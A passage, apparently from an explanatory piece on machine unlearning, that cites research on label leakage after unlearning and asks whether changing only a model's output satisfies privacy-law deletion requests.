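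- **Secrecy about the request itself.** Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, found that an outsider with access only to the unlearned model can often infer which class the developer removed.

It is harder to say whether changing the output is enough when a person asks for their data to be deleted under privacy law. The person asks for the data's influence to be removed, so a developer who has changed only the model's last layer hasn't done what the person asked. But no regulator has adopted a probe score as the test for deletion, and *RULER* presents its measures as technical checks that don't establish legal compliance.
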